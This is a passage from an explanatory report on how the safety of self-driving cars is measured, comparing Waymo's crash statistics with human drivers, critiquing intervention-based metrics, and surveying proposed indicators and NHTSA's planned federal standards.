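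Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during the study, although freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cars also often drove empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. In a preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes examined and 66 per cent of the human ones. The first figure rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, so by this estimate empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

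This weakens IIHS's finding that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. It has less effect on the 68 per cent figure, because damage alone could make a crash reportable.

Waymo also does well in other studies. The company's own peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal (2026). Most of those miles are probably the same ones that IIHS studied, so the two results are not independent. Insurance claims provide a different kind of check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with newer cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

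Those reductions may be larger because claims tend to depend on who was at fault. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the roads they used. They aren't evidence about other companies because, as IIHS notes, only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

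#### Why results with a safety driver may not carry over

When a safety driver is on board, a low crash rate may be largely due to the driver. Waymo's Phoenix data included 18 actual contacts, one of them a collision involving a driverless car. If the simulations were right, there would have been 47 contacts without the safety drivers, who prevented five of the eight most severe.

Adding the prevented contacts back in gives a better estimate, but the car also faces new situations once the driver is gone. At a confusing junction, it can no longer hand over control to her, so it has to find a way through, stop or wait for remote help. Stopping creates risks that never came up during supervised tests.

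A company may also remove the driver only where the car does best. The website Understanding Robots gives two current examples of results that are hard to interpret. In San Francisco, Zoox takes the public only to a dozen or so destinations it has chosen. Tesla serves a large part of the Bay Area, but with a safety driver in every car. The website's author had nearly flawless rides with both and rightly concludes very little from them.

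A shorter MTBI doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable car, either. In California's 2025 figures, Waymo reported a disengagement about every 19,000 miles, while its driverless cars had a police-reportable crash about every 780,000 miles in the IIHS study. If every disengagement had prevented such a crash, and the supervised and driverless cars had been equally capable, the driverless cars would have crashed about 40 times as often as they did.

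#### What crash rates miss

Some dangerous or disruptive behaviour rarely ends in a crash. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). An opinion article in Streetsblog USA also cites blocked bike lanes and obstructed emergency services. An attentive safety driver would probably have taken over in many of these cases, so intervention records could have revealed these problems before crash statistics did.

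### Other measures of safety

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, proposed several alternatives in 2020 on his blog, Safe Autonomy. One is to count "surprises", meaning situations that the designers had not planned for. A disengagement may reveal a surprise, such as a type of vehicle that nobody included in the car's training. But many disengagements have other causes, such as ordinary software bugs, which engineers should fix but not count as surprises.

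If a new surprise appears every few hours in testing, new ones will probably keep appearing at about that rate after launch. Like MTBI, this rate depends on people looking for problems, because a surprise that did no harm is easy to dismiss.

Koopman also describes the "safety performance indicators" in UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. These are used to check the assumptions behind a company's argument that its car is safe. For example, a car might have two computers so that one can take over if the other fails. If one of them fails every ten minutes, the car could still drive all day without an intervention, and its MTBI would be high. But if the designers had assumed one failure a year, they would have greatly underestimated how often both computers would fail at once.

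A company might assume that the car's automatic safe stop works 99 per cent of the time. If it works only 90 per cent of the time, failed stops are ten times as common as the company assumed. Another indicator is how often the software changes its classification of an object, as it did before the Tempe crash. These measures give earlier and more specific warnings than MTBI, but they are hard to compare between companies because each company makes different assumptions.

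Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye argue that a self-driving system's MTBF should be at least as good as human statistics, but that this isn't enough. Human averages include people who drive drunk or text, and we also expect drivers to avoid reckless behaviour even when it causes no crash. They therefore also require the system to eliminate "unreasonable" risk, with the company stating openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable.

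The school bus incidents show why a second requirement is useful, since a car could regularly pass stopped school buses and still have a good crash record. But Mobileye sells self-driving systems, so it would benefit from a test that lets suppliers help define acceptable risk. Being open about that definition helps only if a regulator or another outsider can reject it.

#### NHTSA's planned standards

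The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies", driving tasks that a car must be able to perform, and to write objective, repeatable tests for them. According to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, NHTSA will also choose metrics to predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. A raw MTBI would be a poor metric for a repeatable test because it could change depending on who the safety driver is.

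The work is at an early stage. The agenda gave October 2026 as the date for a first request for public comment. *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (The Legal 500, November 19, 2026) does not mention that request, though it covers NHTSA's October proposals on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles, and a workshop on automated driving planned for December 1 and 2.

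NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency's head told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's current term ends. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. For the next few years, outsiders will probably have to rely on crash reports and whatever else companies choose to publish.

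### What a published MTBI should state

A company that publishes an MTBI should give at least:

- the automated hours and the number of interventions, so that readers can calculate a confidence interval
- the rule for what counts, including planned takeovers and those that come seconds apart
- separate totals for takeover requests, silent failures and precautions
- hours and interventions for each type of road, with typical speeds and weather
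- the dates and software versions
- the safety drivers' training, and their instructions on when to take over
- how many interventions prevented a contact according to simulation, how severe those contacts would have been, and who ran the simulations
- any missed or late interventions, and how the company looked for them
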